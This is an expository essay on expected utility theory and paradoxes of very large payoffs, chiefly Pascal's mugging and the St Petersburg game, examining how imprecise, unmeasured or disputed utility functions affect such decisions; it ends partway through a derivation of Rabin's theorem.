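# Imprecise Utility Functions and Paradoxes of Very Large Payoffs

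## Expected utility and the mugging problem

Expected utility theory is the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty. It assigns each possible outcome a utility, which is a number for how good or bad the outcome is. A person following the theory multiplies each utility by the outcome's probability, adds up the products for each option, and chooses the option with the highest total. This works well enough for insurance policies and coin bets. It becomes awkward when one possible outcome is astronomically good or bad, because an extreme enough utility outweighs almost any improbability, and few people could say how they arrived at that number. In Pascal's mugging, the best-known puzzle of this kind, a stranger with no credentials promises a fabulous reward in exchange for someone's wallet, and the calculation favours handing it over.

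### The terms, in one coin bet

Hájek and Jackson's *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations* begins with a bet on a fair coin that wins $10 on heads and loses $1 on tails.

Each way things could turn out, described as fully as the bettor cares about, is an outcome. A payoff is an amount of some good measured from a stated baseline: here +10, −1 or 0 dollars, counted from the bettor's present wealth. Each face of the coin has a probability of one half. Where a probability expresses how confident a particular person is in a claim, philosophers call it a credence. A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number, and expected utility is the sum, over all the outcomes of an option, of probability times utility:

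EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + …

Hájek and Jackson stipulate that the bettor values every dollar equally, so the utilities of winning, losing and declining are 10, −1 and 0. Taking the bet has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−1) = 4.5 and declining has 0, so the bettor should take it.

That stipulation makes utility equal to payoff, and usually the two differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* repeats an example that the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli gave in 1738. A ticket with an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing costs 9,000 ducats. A rich man may sensibly buy it and a pauper may not. The payoffs and probabilities are the same for both, but the two men differ in how much each further ducat matters to them.

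### What the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem establishes

The same encyclopedia entry shows why expected utility requires more than a ranking of outcomes from worst to best. A walker thinks rain has a probability of 0.6. She gives utility 10 to staying dry without an umbrella, 5 to staying dry while carrying one, and 0 to getting wet. Taking the umbrella then has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it has 4. If the three utilities were instead 8, 4 and 2, the ranking would be the same, but taking the umbrella would have an expected utility of 4 and leaving it 4.4, so leaving it would be the better choice. The choice therefore depends on the gaps between utilities, and something has to determine them.

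John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 how preferences between gambles can do this. Their result concerns lotteries, meaning options that yield given outcomes with given probabilities, and it rests on four axioms:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if she likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, she likes C at least as much as A.
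- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in her ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, leaves her ranking of them unchanged.

If her preferences meet these axioms, there is a utility function whose expected value ranks lotteries exactly as she does. The function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit, which is also how the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales differ.

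The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates the measurement with three holidays. Someone likes Cardiff best, Bangkok next and Amsterdam least. She chooses between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, with the odds adjusted until she is indifferent. If that happens at a three-quarters chance of Cardiff, then Bangkok's utility is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. A scale with Amsterdam at 0, Bangkok at 0.75 and Cardiff at 1 carries the same information as one with them at 1, 4 and 5.

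Each of the axioms is open to dispute. Continuity, for instance, implies that some small enough risk of death is worth taking for $10. Many people recoil from that, although, as the entry notes, the same people would cross a road to pick up a dropped $10 bill. The theorem also turns preferences into numbers, so it can't assign numbers where a person has no preferences. This limit matters a good deal for large payoffs.

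### The St Petersburg game

Very large payoffs posed problems long before expected utility theory had axioms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* traces the problem to a letter that Nicolaus Bernoulli, Daniel's cousin, wrote in 1713. In the modern version, someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads. If the first heads comes on flip n, the player receives 2ⁿ dollars, so the payoff is $2 on the first flip, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on.

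Each further flip halves the probability and doubles the prize, so every term in the sum is worth one dollar:

½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

The sum is infinite, so a player who cared only about expected dollars should pay any price for one game, even though the prize will be $4 or less three times in four.

Gabriel Cramer in 1728 and Daniel Bernoulli in 1738 both replied that utility differs from money, but they proposed different utility functions. Cramer first suggested that money beyond 10 or 20 million coins adds no utility, then offered an alternative in which utility is proportional to the square root of the sum. Bernoulli used the logarithm of a person's wealth. All three functions make the game's expected utility finite, but they imply different prices for the game. With the payoffs above, a ceiling at 2²⁴ dollars (about 17 million) makes the game worth $25, the square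 root makes it worth about $5.80, and the logarithm of the prize alone makes it worth $4.

The square root and logarithm do not solve the problem permanently. Karl Menger pointed out in 1934 that the prizes can be raised to offset the player's declining interest in money, so that the prize for flip n is worth 2ⁿ units of utility. The expected utility is then infinite again for anyone whose utility has no upper limit. Ord (2025) points out another problem in *Evaluating the Infinite*. A one-half chance of playing the game has the same infinite expected utility as playing it for certain, and so does a game with every utility doubled, so expected utility in its ordinary form cannot rank the three.

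Richard Jeffrey objected that anyone who offers the St. Petersburg game is a liar, because they are pretending to have an indefinitely large bank. Alan Hájek and Michael Smithson replied that disbelieving the offer avoids the problem only if one gives it zero credence, since any positive credence multiplied by an infinite expectation is still infinite. Pascal's mugging applies much the same reasoning to a single finite prize.

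### Bostrom's dialogue

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) is a three-page dialogue in which Blaise Pascal meets a mugger who has forgotten his gun. The mugger offers to bring back twice the value of Pascal's wallet tomorrow, or even ten times, if Pascal hands it over now. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will keep such a promise at about 1 in 1,000, so the mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times the value. Pascal reasonably replies that he might give a 1 in 1,000 chance to seeing 100 livres again, but would give a much lower chance to receiving 20,000, because he doubts that the mugger has the money.

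The mugger then changes the kind of promise. He claims magical powers that let him deliver any finite quantity of utility, and he asks for Pascal's credence before he names a quantity. Pascal gives 1 in a quadrillion to the powers. To the claim that the mugger has them and will also keep any promise he makes that night, however extravagant, he gives 1 in 10 quadrillion, or 10⁻¹⁶. This answer costs him his earlier defence: he has named one credence for promises of every size. (How credence ought to vary with the size of a promise is a question about priors, the credences a person holds before the evidence at hand.)

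The 10 livres in Pascal's wallet are worth one happy day to him, which the mugger calls 1 Util. A promise of 10 quadrillion happy days would make the deal exactly fair, and the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion, or 10¹⁸. At a probability of 10⁻¹⁶, the expected value of this offer is 10¹⁸ × 10⁻¹⁶ = 100 happy days. Subtracting the one day that the wallet is worth leaves an expected gain of 99, or "nearly 100 Utils" in the mugger's words. Pascal says he has come to doubt the mathematics of infinity. The mugger assures him that his own powers are strictly finite, and Pascal hands over the wallet.

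Pascal has already agreed that he maximises expected utility and has made four concessions about what he values. The mugger says he may not need all four, but with this offer Pascal could have kept his wallet by refusing any one of them. The alternatives in the table are illustrations, and each figure should be compared with the wallet's value of 1 Util.

| Pascal's concession | An alternative | Expected utility of the promise |
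|---|---|---|
| Utility is unbounded | It never exceeds 1 trillion Utils | At most 0.0001 |
| Utility is linear in happy days | It is the square root of the number of days | 0.0000001 |
| No risk aversion | He squares each probability before multiplying | 10⁻¹⁴ |
| No discounting of later days | He discounts by 1% a year, with the days coming one after another | About 4 × 10⁻¹² |

With a limit that low, or with a steady discount rate, no promise of extra days could be worth the wallet. The square root and the squared probability only raise the number of days the mugger must promise. Under either of them, a promise of 10³² days is worth as much as the wallet.

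Pascal's concessions that utility is linear in days of life and that he is not risk averse may be a single concession, depending on what utility means. Suppose it means von Neumann-Morgenstern utility, with zero set at no extra days. Then if 10¹⁸ days have 10¹⁸ times the utility of one day, Pascal is indifferent between a 1 in 10¹⁸ chance of them and one day for certain. The mugger offers a hundred times that chance, so a Pascal with this preference needs no further persuading. On this reading, linearity in days of life is the same as the absence of risk aversion about them. If utility instead measures how much good the days contain, the two are separate assumptions. Someone could agree that 2,000 happy days contain twice the good of 1,000 and still refuse to trade a certainty of 1,000 for an even chance of 2,000. Bostrom's Pascal cannot refuse the mugger on this ground, because he says that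 he does not believe in risk aversion.

Hájek and Jackson extend the case to a random person in a stadium, who might also have such powers, with some tiny probability. By the same reasoning, Pascal should walk up to strangers and give them wallets. But some of those strangers might repay him with ages of misery, and once he includes those possibilities, it is no longer clear what the expected utility of giving is.

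### Yudkowsky's earlier version

Bostrom credits the name to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had posed the problem two years earlier in a blog post, *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). In the post, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people.

The arrows are computer scientist Donald Knuth's notation, in which each extra arrow repeats the operation before it. One arrow is ordinary exponentiation, so 3^3 = 27. Two arrows make a tower of powers, so 3^^3 = 3^(3^3) = 3^27 = 7,625,597,484,987. Three arrows repeat the tower-building, so 3^^^3 is a tower of threes more than 7.6 trillion layers tall. Four arrows can be explained with a sequence that starts at 3, where each later number is a tower of threes as tall as the number before it. The second number is about 7.6 trillion, the third is 3^^^3, and the number at position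 3^^^3 is 3^^^^3.

Yudkowsky imagines a probability written as a decimal point followed by as many zeros as the Bible has letters, and then a 1. Multiplying 3^^^^3 by this fraction still gives, for all practical purposes, 3^^^^3. He posed the problem for a hypothetical AI that assigns probabilities by a version of Solomonoff induction, a formal rule that favours hypotheses that a short computer program can generate. A few symbols are enough to specify 3^^^^3, so under such a rule the stakes can grow far faster than the probability shrinks. Yudkowsky offered no solution, but wrote that he would sooner doubt his grasp of rationality than pay the five dollars.

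Bostrom's mugger promises one man more of a good he already enjoys, whereas Yudkowsky's threatens to kill other people. Yudkowsky's victim therefore needs a view on how the badness of deaths adds up across people, as well as a credence in the threat.

### Three ways a utility function can be imprecise

Both muggings depend on the utility of an outcome that nobody has ever faced. A utility function may not give a value for that outcome because the function is unmeasured in that range, indeterminate, or disputed. These three problems call for different treatment, and a single case can involve all of them.

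A utility function is unmeasured where nobody has found out what the person's preferences imply. The holiday method needs gambles that she can judge, and to place 10¹⁸ days on a linear scale it would need her honest reaction to a chance of 1 in 10¹⁸. People usually measure the function over familiar amounts and extend the line. Suppose Pascal's utility is linear up to 30,000 days, roughly a long human life, and grows only logarithmically after that, joining smoothly.[^] All his choices about ordinary lifespans fit this function as well as they fit the straight line. At 10¹⁸ days, the straight line gives 10¹⁸ Utils and the other function gives fewer than a million, which turns the expected gain of 99 days into a loss of almost exactly one day. The gap between the functions widens as the mugger promises more days. The second function is still unbounded, so the mugger could persuade Pascal by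 promising a number of days with about 145 billion digits, which is far smaller than 3^^^3.

Indeterminacy is different, because there is no hidden answer for better measurement to find. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says there may be no good answer to whether an ascetic monk's life contains more good than a happy libertine's. Assigning utilities forces an answer anyway, because a function that gives each outcome a real number makes all outcomes comparable, as the encyclopedia's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) notes in its survey of rivals to expected utility theory. Hájek and Jackson suggest using a range of utilities to model a person whose values are indeterminate. Their example is how much you value your neighbour's having a can of tuna in the pantry.

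Some imprecision in Pascal's utilities makes no difference to his decision. If he is unsure only whether each promised day is worth half a Util or two, his expected gain is between 49 and 199 Utils, and he pays either way. Imprecision about the shape of his utility function matters more. Let the utility of x days be xᵃ, and suppose nothing about Pascal settles where a lies between 0.8 and 1. Two days are then worth between 1.74 and 2 Utils, a difference he might never notice, but the expected value of the mugger's promise ranges from 0.025 to 100 Utils. Pascal should pay only if a is greater than 8/9, which means that two days are worth more than 1.85 times as much as one. It is hard to believe that anyone's attitude to a second happy day is precise enough to settle whether it meets that threshold.

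Disputed utility functions may each be perfectly precise. Cramér's square root and Bernoulli's logarithm both are, and two people who held them would simply disagree, as might supporters of two moral theories about the value of a very large population. When payoffs are small, they can often ignore the disagreement because the same act is best under both functions. As payoffs grow, the functions diverge, and a compromise between them tends to favour whichever assigns the larger numbers. For example, the mugger's offer is a gain of 99 under the straight line and a loss of about 1 under the function that bends at 30,000 days, so a weighted average favours paying as soon as the straight line has more than 1% of the weight. If the mugger multiplies his promise by a thousand, a weight of about 1 in 100,000 is enough.

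Even that average assumes that a Util means the same in both functions. Here it does, because both assign one day the value 1. Von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities are not generally comparable between people, because each person's zero and unit are arbitrary, so a 10 on Alice's scale need not match a 10 on Bob's.

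## Stating what the large number counts

In Bostrom's dialogue, the bargaining moves from livres to happy days to Utils within a few lines, and Pascal never objects, although these are different kinds of quantity. Multiplying 10¹⁸ days by a probability doesn't give an expected utility unless we specify how utility depends on days. The first repair to a badly posed problem is therefore to say what its large number counts.

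### Amount, value and utility

*A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (Beckstead and Thomas 2020) discusses payoffs such as extra years of happy life and numbers of lives saved. The number of years or lives doesn't determine how good a payoff is, since one person may think the tenth extra year is as good as the first and another may think it is half as good. Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility measures only what someone would risk to get the payoff, which is different from both its size and how good it is.

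Beckstead and Thomas point out that the value of a payoff could grow without limit while its utility stays below a ceiling, if the agent is cautious enough about gambling with value. Even with milder caution, value and utility can differ greatly at this scale. Suppose value grows as the square root of the number of days, and utility as the square root of value. Then 10¹⁸ days have 10⁹ times the value of one day, but only about 32,000 times its utility. Someone who saw only which gambles the agent accepts could observe the combined effect, a fourth root, but couldn't tell how much of it came from how she values days and how much from her caution.

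Even the amount can be unclear, because a promise of 10¹⁸ days, or about 2.7 quadrillion years, could refer to calendar time or to time as Pascal experiences it. Mogensen, in *Welfare and felt duration*, observes that a minute sometimes feels much longer than a minute, and that different kinds of minds might differ greatly in how they experience time. If Pascal's mind ran a thousand times faster than usual, he would experience 10¹⁸ days in 10¹⁵ calendar days.

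| The mugger promises | What the promise settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ happy days | The amount, once "day" means either clock time or felt time | How good the days are, and what Pascal would risk for them |
| Something 10¹⁸ times as good as a happy day | The value, measured from a stated zero | What Pascal would risk for it |
| 10¹⁸ Utils, in the von Neumann-Morgenstern sense | What Pascal would risk for it | Which outcome this is, and whether there is one |

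### What a number of utils asserts

*Pinpointing Utility*, a 2013 post on the discussion forum LessWrong, begins with a wizard who turns you into a whale for a day, which is supposedly worth "10.3 Awesomes". The figure has no meaning until someone names a starting point and a unit. Suppose the starting point is a normal day and the unit is the difference that a tasty sandwich makes to it. If the whale day is 500 sandwiches better than a normal day, you are indifferent between a normal day with a sandwich and a normal day with a 1 in 500 chance of becoming a whale. This doesn't mean that 500 sandwiches would be as good as a day as a whale, because the unit is the difference that one sandwich makes, and few people would enjoy the five-hundredth.

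Ratios of utilities depend on the starting point. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*, they are meaningful only if something gives one option a privileged utility of zero. In the encyclopedia's holiday example, Bangkok and Cardiff can be assigned utilities of 0.75 and 1 or, equally well, 4 and 5, so Cardiff has either 1.33 or 1.25 times the utility of Bangkok. The phrase "10¹⁸ times the utility of a happy day" is therefore incomplete without "counting from no extra days".

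With that addition, it means that Pascal would give up a happy day for any chance of the promised outcome better than 1 in 10¹⁸. The chance of flipping fifty-nine heads in a row is a little better, about 1 in 5.8 × 10¹⁷. Suppose a stranger asks Pascal to give up a happy day for a chance to win the prize by flipping fifty-nine heads in a row, and Pascal has no doubt that the stranger would deliver it. If he refuses, the prize is not worth 10¹⁸ Utils to him, however many days it contains.

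Translation also shows what a seemingly harmless assumption about utility implies. If a person's utility is linear in years of life, she should accept a gamble that has a 60% chance of doubling her remaining years and otherwise kills her, because 0.6 × 2 is more than 1. *Pinpointing Utility* holds that arguments for valuing every year equally have no bearing on her utility function if they have nothing to do with uncertainty. Another LessWrong post, *Underappreciated points about utility functions (of both sorts)* (2020), distinguishes the utility functions that represent an agent's preferences from those that utilitarians want to add up across people. Economists have long disputed whether the two are really different.

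### Whether utility measures goodness

John Harsanyi gave the classic argument for identifying them in 1955. Suppose that each member of a society has preferences that satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, and that a social ranking of lotteries does too. Suppose also that the social ranking treats two lotteries as equally good whenever every member is indifferent between them. Harsanyi proved that social utility must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, and he took this to support utilitarianism.

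Amartya Sen objected in the 1970s that the theorem shows less than this, and John Weymark set out the objection in detail in 1991. Von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities conveniently represent a person's preferences among gambles, but they don't necessarily measure how well off the person is. Their sum across people may therefore not be a total of well-being.

Suppose a person's well-being is the number of happy days they get, and their utility, on a scale common to everyone, is the square root of that number. A government can give 10,000 happy days to one person or 100 each to eleven people. Total utility is 100 in the first case and 11 × 10 = 110 in the second, so it is higher if the days go to the eleven. Total well-being is higher if they go to the one person, because the eleven would get only 1,100 days between them. Harsanyi would call choosing by total utility utilitarian. On Sen's view,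 it is a different moral rule, one that gives less weight to benefits for people who already have a lot.

A defender of Harsanyi can ask for evidence that 10,000 days are a hundred times as good as 100 days, when everyone in the example would prefer a certain 100 days to a one-in-ten chance of 10,000. The risks people will take for something are at least good evidence of how much it matters to them. Beckstead and Thomas cite the philosopher John Broome for the view that the question "how much better?" is at best ambiguous, and that expected value theory might supply its meaning. If Broome is right, nobody can consistently hold that the mugger's days are 10¹⁸ times as good as one day and refuse to gamble accordingly. But a person who thinks two years are twice as good as one and won't gamble on that basis seems merely cautious, and it would be odd to tell her she is wrong about how good the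 second year is.

The inference from "a quadrillion days contain a quadrillion times as much good" to "they have a quadrillion times the utility" needs a premise that Harsanyi accepted and Sen denied. To draw this inference, anyone who sides with Sen needs a separate argument that people ought to be neutral about risks to the good. An analyst doesn't have to resolve this disagreement, but does have to say which position they are assuming.

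### Units of well-being

Even if we can measure well-being without relying on gambles, it might have no natural unit. In *Utils and Shmutils*, Nebel (2021) imagines measuring it in either utils or shmutils, with each util equal to a fixed number of shmutils. A moral ranking of outcomes obviously shouldn't depend on which unit we use. Matthew Adler, whose book Nebel was reviewing, and many economists concluded that the ranking also mustn't change if we multiply everyone's well-being by the same number.

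Nebel thinks this conclusion confuses changing a unit with changing a quantity. Writing a kilogram as 1,000 grams leaves the mass the same, whereas doubling the mass of everything is a real change. He gives the example of a tree that doubles in height every year. Its height after a time t is its starting height multiplied by 2^(t / 1 year). The "1 year" in the exponent is itself a quantity of time, so we can replace it with 12 months without affecting the tree. The formula treats long and short periods differently, but that doesn't make years the one correct unit of time. A moral rule can contain constants of the same kind, such as a level of well-being below which people's interests count for more.

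Nebel writes about distributions of well-being among people, but the point also applies to one person's gambles. Suppose that a person's ranking of gambles had to stay the same whenever someone multiplied all the payoffs by the same number. With zero utility at the baseline, her utility function would have to be a power of the payoff, xᵃ with a above zero. Every such function grows without limit, so an observation about units would be enough to rule out bounded utility.

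Changing the unit in which we count payoffs doesn't change how a bounded utility function ranks gambles, provided we convert its constant too. Take the limited-growth function, u(x) = B(1 − exp(−x/B)), which is nearly linear for payoffs far below B and never exceeds B. (One of the functions that Nebel defends has the same exponential form.) If B is 30,000 days, then 10,000 days have a utility of about 8,500. If we count in hours instead and write B as 720,000 hours, the ranking of all gambles stays the same. If we convert x to hours but leave B as 30,000, we lower the upper bound to 1,250 days and have a different utility function. Nebel admits that a constant of this kind makes a theory less simple, which is a drawback particularly when we have no independent reason to believe in the constant. It is reasonable to ask why B should be 30,000 days, but the absence of a natural unit is no reason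 to reject B.

### Whose utility, and from which baseline

Yudkowsky's stranger threatens to kill 3^^^^3 people. A few paragraphs later, when Yudkowsky discusses how an AI might respond, he describes the stakes as "3^^^^3 units of expected utility". Converting a number of deaths into utility requires somebody's utility function.

If the calculation is supposed to guide the person with the five dollars, it has to use her utility function. *Pinpointing Utility* explains that the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms assign a utility to each outcome, not to each person in it. Her function also describes her concern for strangers, which under the axioms may or may not be proportional to the number of strangers.

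She might prefer to start from an impartial view on which 3^^^^3 deaths are 3^^^^3 times as bad as one, but that view needs defending too. *Person-affecting utilitarianism* calls total utilitarianism underspecified because "add up the values" gives the form of a theory but leaves open what kind of value to add. In *The Sum of Well-Being*, Nebel (2023) asks whether well-being can be added across people at all. We can add lengths because laying two rods end to end produces something whose length is the sum of theirs. Nebel examines several possible ways of combining lives that would correspond to this, such as putting them side by side or in sequence.

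Whether carrying out the threat would make things worse can depend on the baseline. The stranger says that he will simulate 3^^^^3 people and kill them, which suggests that they won't exist unless he carries out the threat. If each would have a short life worth 10 units of well-being, someone who simply adds up well-being must count the plan as a gain of 10 × 3^^^^3 compared with their never living. Critical-level utilitarians, whose view Nebel discusses in *Utils and Shmutils*, think that adding a person makes things worse if her well-being is below some positive level. If that level is 15, the plan is a loss of 5 × 3^^^^3. If the people are already alive in the simulation and would otherwise go on living, they lose the rest of their lives. Yudkowsky's readers presumably imagine something like this, but the story doesn't specify it.

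Baselines also matter to a single person when utility is curved. If Pascal's utility is the square root of his days, counted from tonight, the mugger's 10¹⁸ days have 10⁹ times the utility of one extra day. If the days are counted from his birth instead, and he has lived 15,000 of them, the next day adds only about 0.004 to the square root, so the 10¹⁸ days have about 245 billion times its utility. Changing the baseline, with the same formula, makes the promise about 245 times as attractive relative to the wallet.

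Resetting the baseline for each choice is also unsafe. Nebel describes two equally miserable people, Ann and Bob, and a moral rule that adds up the square roots of their well-being. The options are to benefit both by 1 unit or Bob alone by 3. If we set zero at the lowest level either person would have in any available outcome, the rule favours benefiting both. Adding a third option that makes each of them 100 units worse off moves zero down to that level. The rule then favours benefiting Bob alone, although nobody has any reason to choose the new option.

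### Whether exact copies count separately

There may not be 3^^^^3 different people to kill. *A Thought on Pascal's Mugging*, a LessWrong post from 2010, reports Michael Vassar's suggestion that any number of identical lives should have the same utility as one. The number of distinct human lives is finite if a brain has finitely many distinguishable states and a life has a limited length.

We can make a generous estimate of the number of distinct human lives. The physicist Jacob Bekenstein derived a limit on the information that a region of given size and energy can hold. For an object with the size and mass of a human brain, this limit is roughly 10⁴² bits, which allows 2^(10⁴²) states. Suppose the brain can enter a new state at each of 10⁵⁴ moments, enough to divide a century more finely than any physical process that we know of. Then there are at most 2^(10⁹⁶) distinct lives of a century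 or less. A tower of five threes is already larger than that, and 3^^^3 is a tower of more than 7.6 trillion threes. If each life has a limited value and copies add nothing, the total value of human lives has an upper limit that is tiny compared with 3^^^^3.

This limit is still much too high to justify keeping the five dollars. Yudkowsky's illustrative probability had as many zeros as the Bible has letters, which is a few million. The number of possible lives has about 3 × 10⁹⁵ digits, so dividing it by a number with a few million digits hardly changes how many digits it has. The stranger only has to lower his figure to the limit. In Bostrom's dialogue the suggestion makes no difference, because 10¹⁸ happy days could easily all be different.

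Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, argues that copies do count. He asks whether two brains in exactly the same conscious state have two experiences or one, and calls the two answers Duplication and Unification. If Unification were true, copying a brain in severe pain would be harmless, and torturing someone would add no pain to the world if an exact copy of the victim's brain state existed elsewhere. Bostrom says current physics makes this a real possibility, because the universe may well be infinite, and an infinite universe would almost certainly contain every possible human brain state. Unification would then imply that nothing we did could cause pain or pleasure that wouldn't have existed anyway.

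He also has an argument about evidence. Cosmologists measure the temperature of the cosmic background radiation at 2.7 K. In an infinite universe, some observers will read 3.1 K because of faulty instruments or delusions, but if the true figure is 2.7 K, far more will read 2.7 K. This is why a reading is evidence of the true temperature. If identical experiences count only once, both readings occur in about as many distinct versions, so their frequencies no longer favour either temperature.

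The philosopher Arnold Zuboff was the only explicit supporter of Unification Bostrom found. Zuboff imagines two identical brains on opposite sides of an operating table, receiving the same sensory inputs. A surgeon swaps a small piece of one for the matching piece of the other, and continues until all the matter has changed sides. You never seem to move across the table, yet you end up on the other side, so Zuboff concludes that you were on both sides all along. Bostrom replies that there were two matching streams of experience throughout, and that it makes no difference whether we say the brains have changed places or exchanged their matter.

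One objection to Bostrom's ethical argument is that unwelcome consequences don't make a view false. A contributor to a 2008 mailing-list discussion, who signs himself Bruno, called the argument "wishful thinking". The infinite universe is also a problem for Duplication. If infinitely many copies of a pain already exist, one more is a new experience, but the total is infinite either way. Under Duplication, a torturer therefore still causes pain, but doesn't change the total that a utilitarian wants to compute.

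Vassar's suggestion doesn't strictly need Unification. It is about utility, so a person could accept that two copies have two experiences and still care about having more kinds of good life rather than more copies of the same one. That attitude is fairly natural towards a billion identical paradises but much harder to take towards a billion identical people in agony, so it gives little protection against a mugger who threatens pain.

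Bostrom finds a further complication in partly duplicated brains. He imagines a computer that runs a conscious mind, in which every wire is split lengthwise by a slowly thickening layer of insulation until there are two separate computers. He argues that in some versions of the intermediate stages, the number of identical experiences is a fraction between one and two. A threat against 3^^^^3 simulated people may therefore have no definite number of victims unless the person making it specifies how the simulation works.

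### Threats in units of disutility

Nick Tarleton, in a comment on Yudkowsky's post, proposed that the stranger threaten 3^^^^3 units of disutility, as measured by the victim's own utility function, instead of deaths. This more careful wording may seem to remove all these questions. *A Thought on Pascal's Mugging* concedes that Vassar's idea about identical lives is irrelevant to this version. The questions about baselines and whose utility is at stake are also irrelevant, since the victim's function already answers them.

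But the new wording assumes that her function gives some outcome a utility that low. In one of the first replies to the 2010 post, a commenter asks whether any such outcome exists. If her utility has a lower limit, none does, and the threat describes something impossible, like a temperature below absolute zero. If the unit is the loss of five dollars, the threatened outcome is so bad that she would pay five dollars to remove a 1 in 3^^^^3 chance of it. None of her past choices suggests that she has such a preference.

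We can stipulate that she does have it, for example by making her utility linear in the number of deaths. A puzzle then remains however the threat is worded, because expected utility theory requires her to pay unless paying reduces the probability of the outcome by less than about 1 in 3^^^^3. But the puzzle concerns agents with that utility function. Her willingness to pay at such odds was part of the stipulation, so it cannot show that expected utility theory leads people with ordinary preferences to absurd choices.

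Some people have reasons to accept the stipulation. Beckstead and Thomas point out that on the most natural reading of utilitarianism, improving n lives by a given amount does n times as much good as improving one, with no upper limit. A utilitarian who also thinks we should be neutral about risks to the total good is committed to a utility function that is linear in lives. They must take the stranger's threat seriously or revise one of those two views. Pascal agreed only that he liked happy days, which does not commit him to a linear utility function.

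## How far human choices fix a utility function

Assuming that a utility function stays linear out to 10¹⁸ days is a large assumption, and the obvious way to check it is to look at people's choices. Economists and psychologists have spent decades measuring how people value money, health and lives saved. We can learn a fair amount from their results about payoffs of ordinary size, but very little about payoffs like the mugger's.

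### Three ways to measure utility

The standard gamble applies the method of the three holidays to whatever a researcher wants to measure. In health research, a respondent might choose between living with chronic back pain and having an operation that either cures her or kills her. If she is indifferent when the operation has an 80% chance of success, life with back pain has a utility of 0.8 on a scale where death is 0 and full health is 1.

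A time trade-off might ask a respondent how many years in full health would be as good as ten years with back pain. If she answers seven, researchers usually score the condition at 0.7, which assumes that each year adds as much as the last. If the value of a stretch of life grows as the square root of its length, the same answer implies a score of 0.84. Because the question involves no gamble, the score measures how good the years are. Anyone who agrees with Sen will want a further argument before treating the score as a von Neumann-Morgenstern utility.

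The third method is to ask people what they would pay. For goods that nobody sells, economists use contingent valuation, which the Congressional Research Service's *Natural Resources* describes as a survey method for estimating how much people value public goods simply because those goods exist. The answers are amounts of money, so they can't go far beyond what a household can afford.

All three methods work best with amounts and odds that respondents can picture, such as ten years of back pain or a 5% chance of dying in surgery, so they cover only payoffs far smaller than the one the mugger promises.

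### Two functions that fit the same choices

The limited-growth function, u(x) = B(1 − exp(−x/B)), shows how much this matters when it is compared with the linear function u(x) = x, where x is in days. If B is 10⁶ days, or about 2,700 years, both functions give one day a utility of about 1.

| Payoff in days | Linear utility | Limited-growth utility, B = 10⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9999995 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 9,950 |
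| 30,000 | 30,000 | 29,554 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 632,121 |
| 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁸ | 1,000,000 |

At 30,000 days, about a lifetime, the linear and limited-growth functions differ by 1.5%. In Bostrom's gamble, where 10¹⁸ days have a probability of 10⁻¹⁶, the promise has an expected utility of 100 under the linear function and 10⁻¹⁰ under the limited-growth function, a difference of a factor of 10¹². The wallet is worth 1, so Pascal should hand it over under the linear function and keep it under the limited-growth function.

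It would be hard to distinguish these functions with a standard gamble. Suppose we ask people what chance of living 30,000 days, with immediate death otherwise, is as good as living 15,000 days for certain. Someone with the linear function will answer 50%, and someone with the limited-growth function 50.4%. If answers have a standard deviation of five percentage points, we need about 700 of them before the gap is twice the standard error of the average. Even then, a bias of half a point shared by all respondents would be enough to hide the gap.

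Better data would raise the lowest plausible value of B but would not set an upper limit. If interviews could establish that a lifetime has at least 90% of its linear utility, B could still be anything above about 140,000 days. Pascal should pay the mugger only if B is more than about 10¹⁶ days. At that value, the utility of a 30,000-day life is only about four thousandths of a second less than its linear value, a difference too small for any interview ever to measure.

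We can avoid asking about tiny probabilities by building a chain of gambles with moderate odds. We ask Pascal what chance of 10 days is as good as one day for certain, then what chance of 100 days is as good as 10 for certain, and so on through eighteen steps to 10¹⁸ days. If his utility is linear, he answers 10% every time. With the limited-growth function, his answers stay close to 10% until the step from 10,000 days to 100,000, where he asks for 10.5%. He asks for 15% at the next step, then 63%, and near certainty after that.

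This is the right kind of question, but fourteen of the eighteen steps involve lives longer than anyone has lived, and small errors compound from step to step. If Pascal requires a 13% chance at each step instead of 10%, multiplying his answers together makes the promise worth slightly less than the wallet. It's hard to see how he would know which he requires when choosing between ten billion days and a hundred billion.

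### Rabin's theorem

Extrapolating from choices about small bets can also produce too much caution. In *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory* (2000), the economist Matthew Rabin showed this for someone who would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 at any level of wealth. If she maximises expected utility and her utility function for wealth is concave, meaning that each further dollar is worth no more to her than the one before, she must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any amount, however large.

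To see why, call the utility she would lose with her first $100 one unit. Since she refuses the bet, gaining $110 is worth at most one unit. She would refuse it again if she were $110 richer, so the second $110 is worth no more than the $100 just below it. That $100 is the top part of the first $110, and by concavity it is worth at most 10/11 of the whole. Each further $110 is therefore worth at most 10/11 as much as the one before, and all possible gains together are worth no more than

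1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + … = 11 units.

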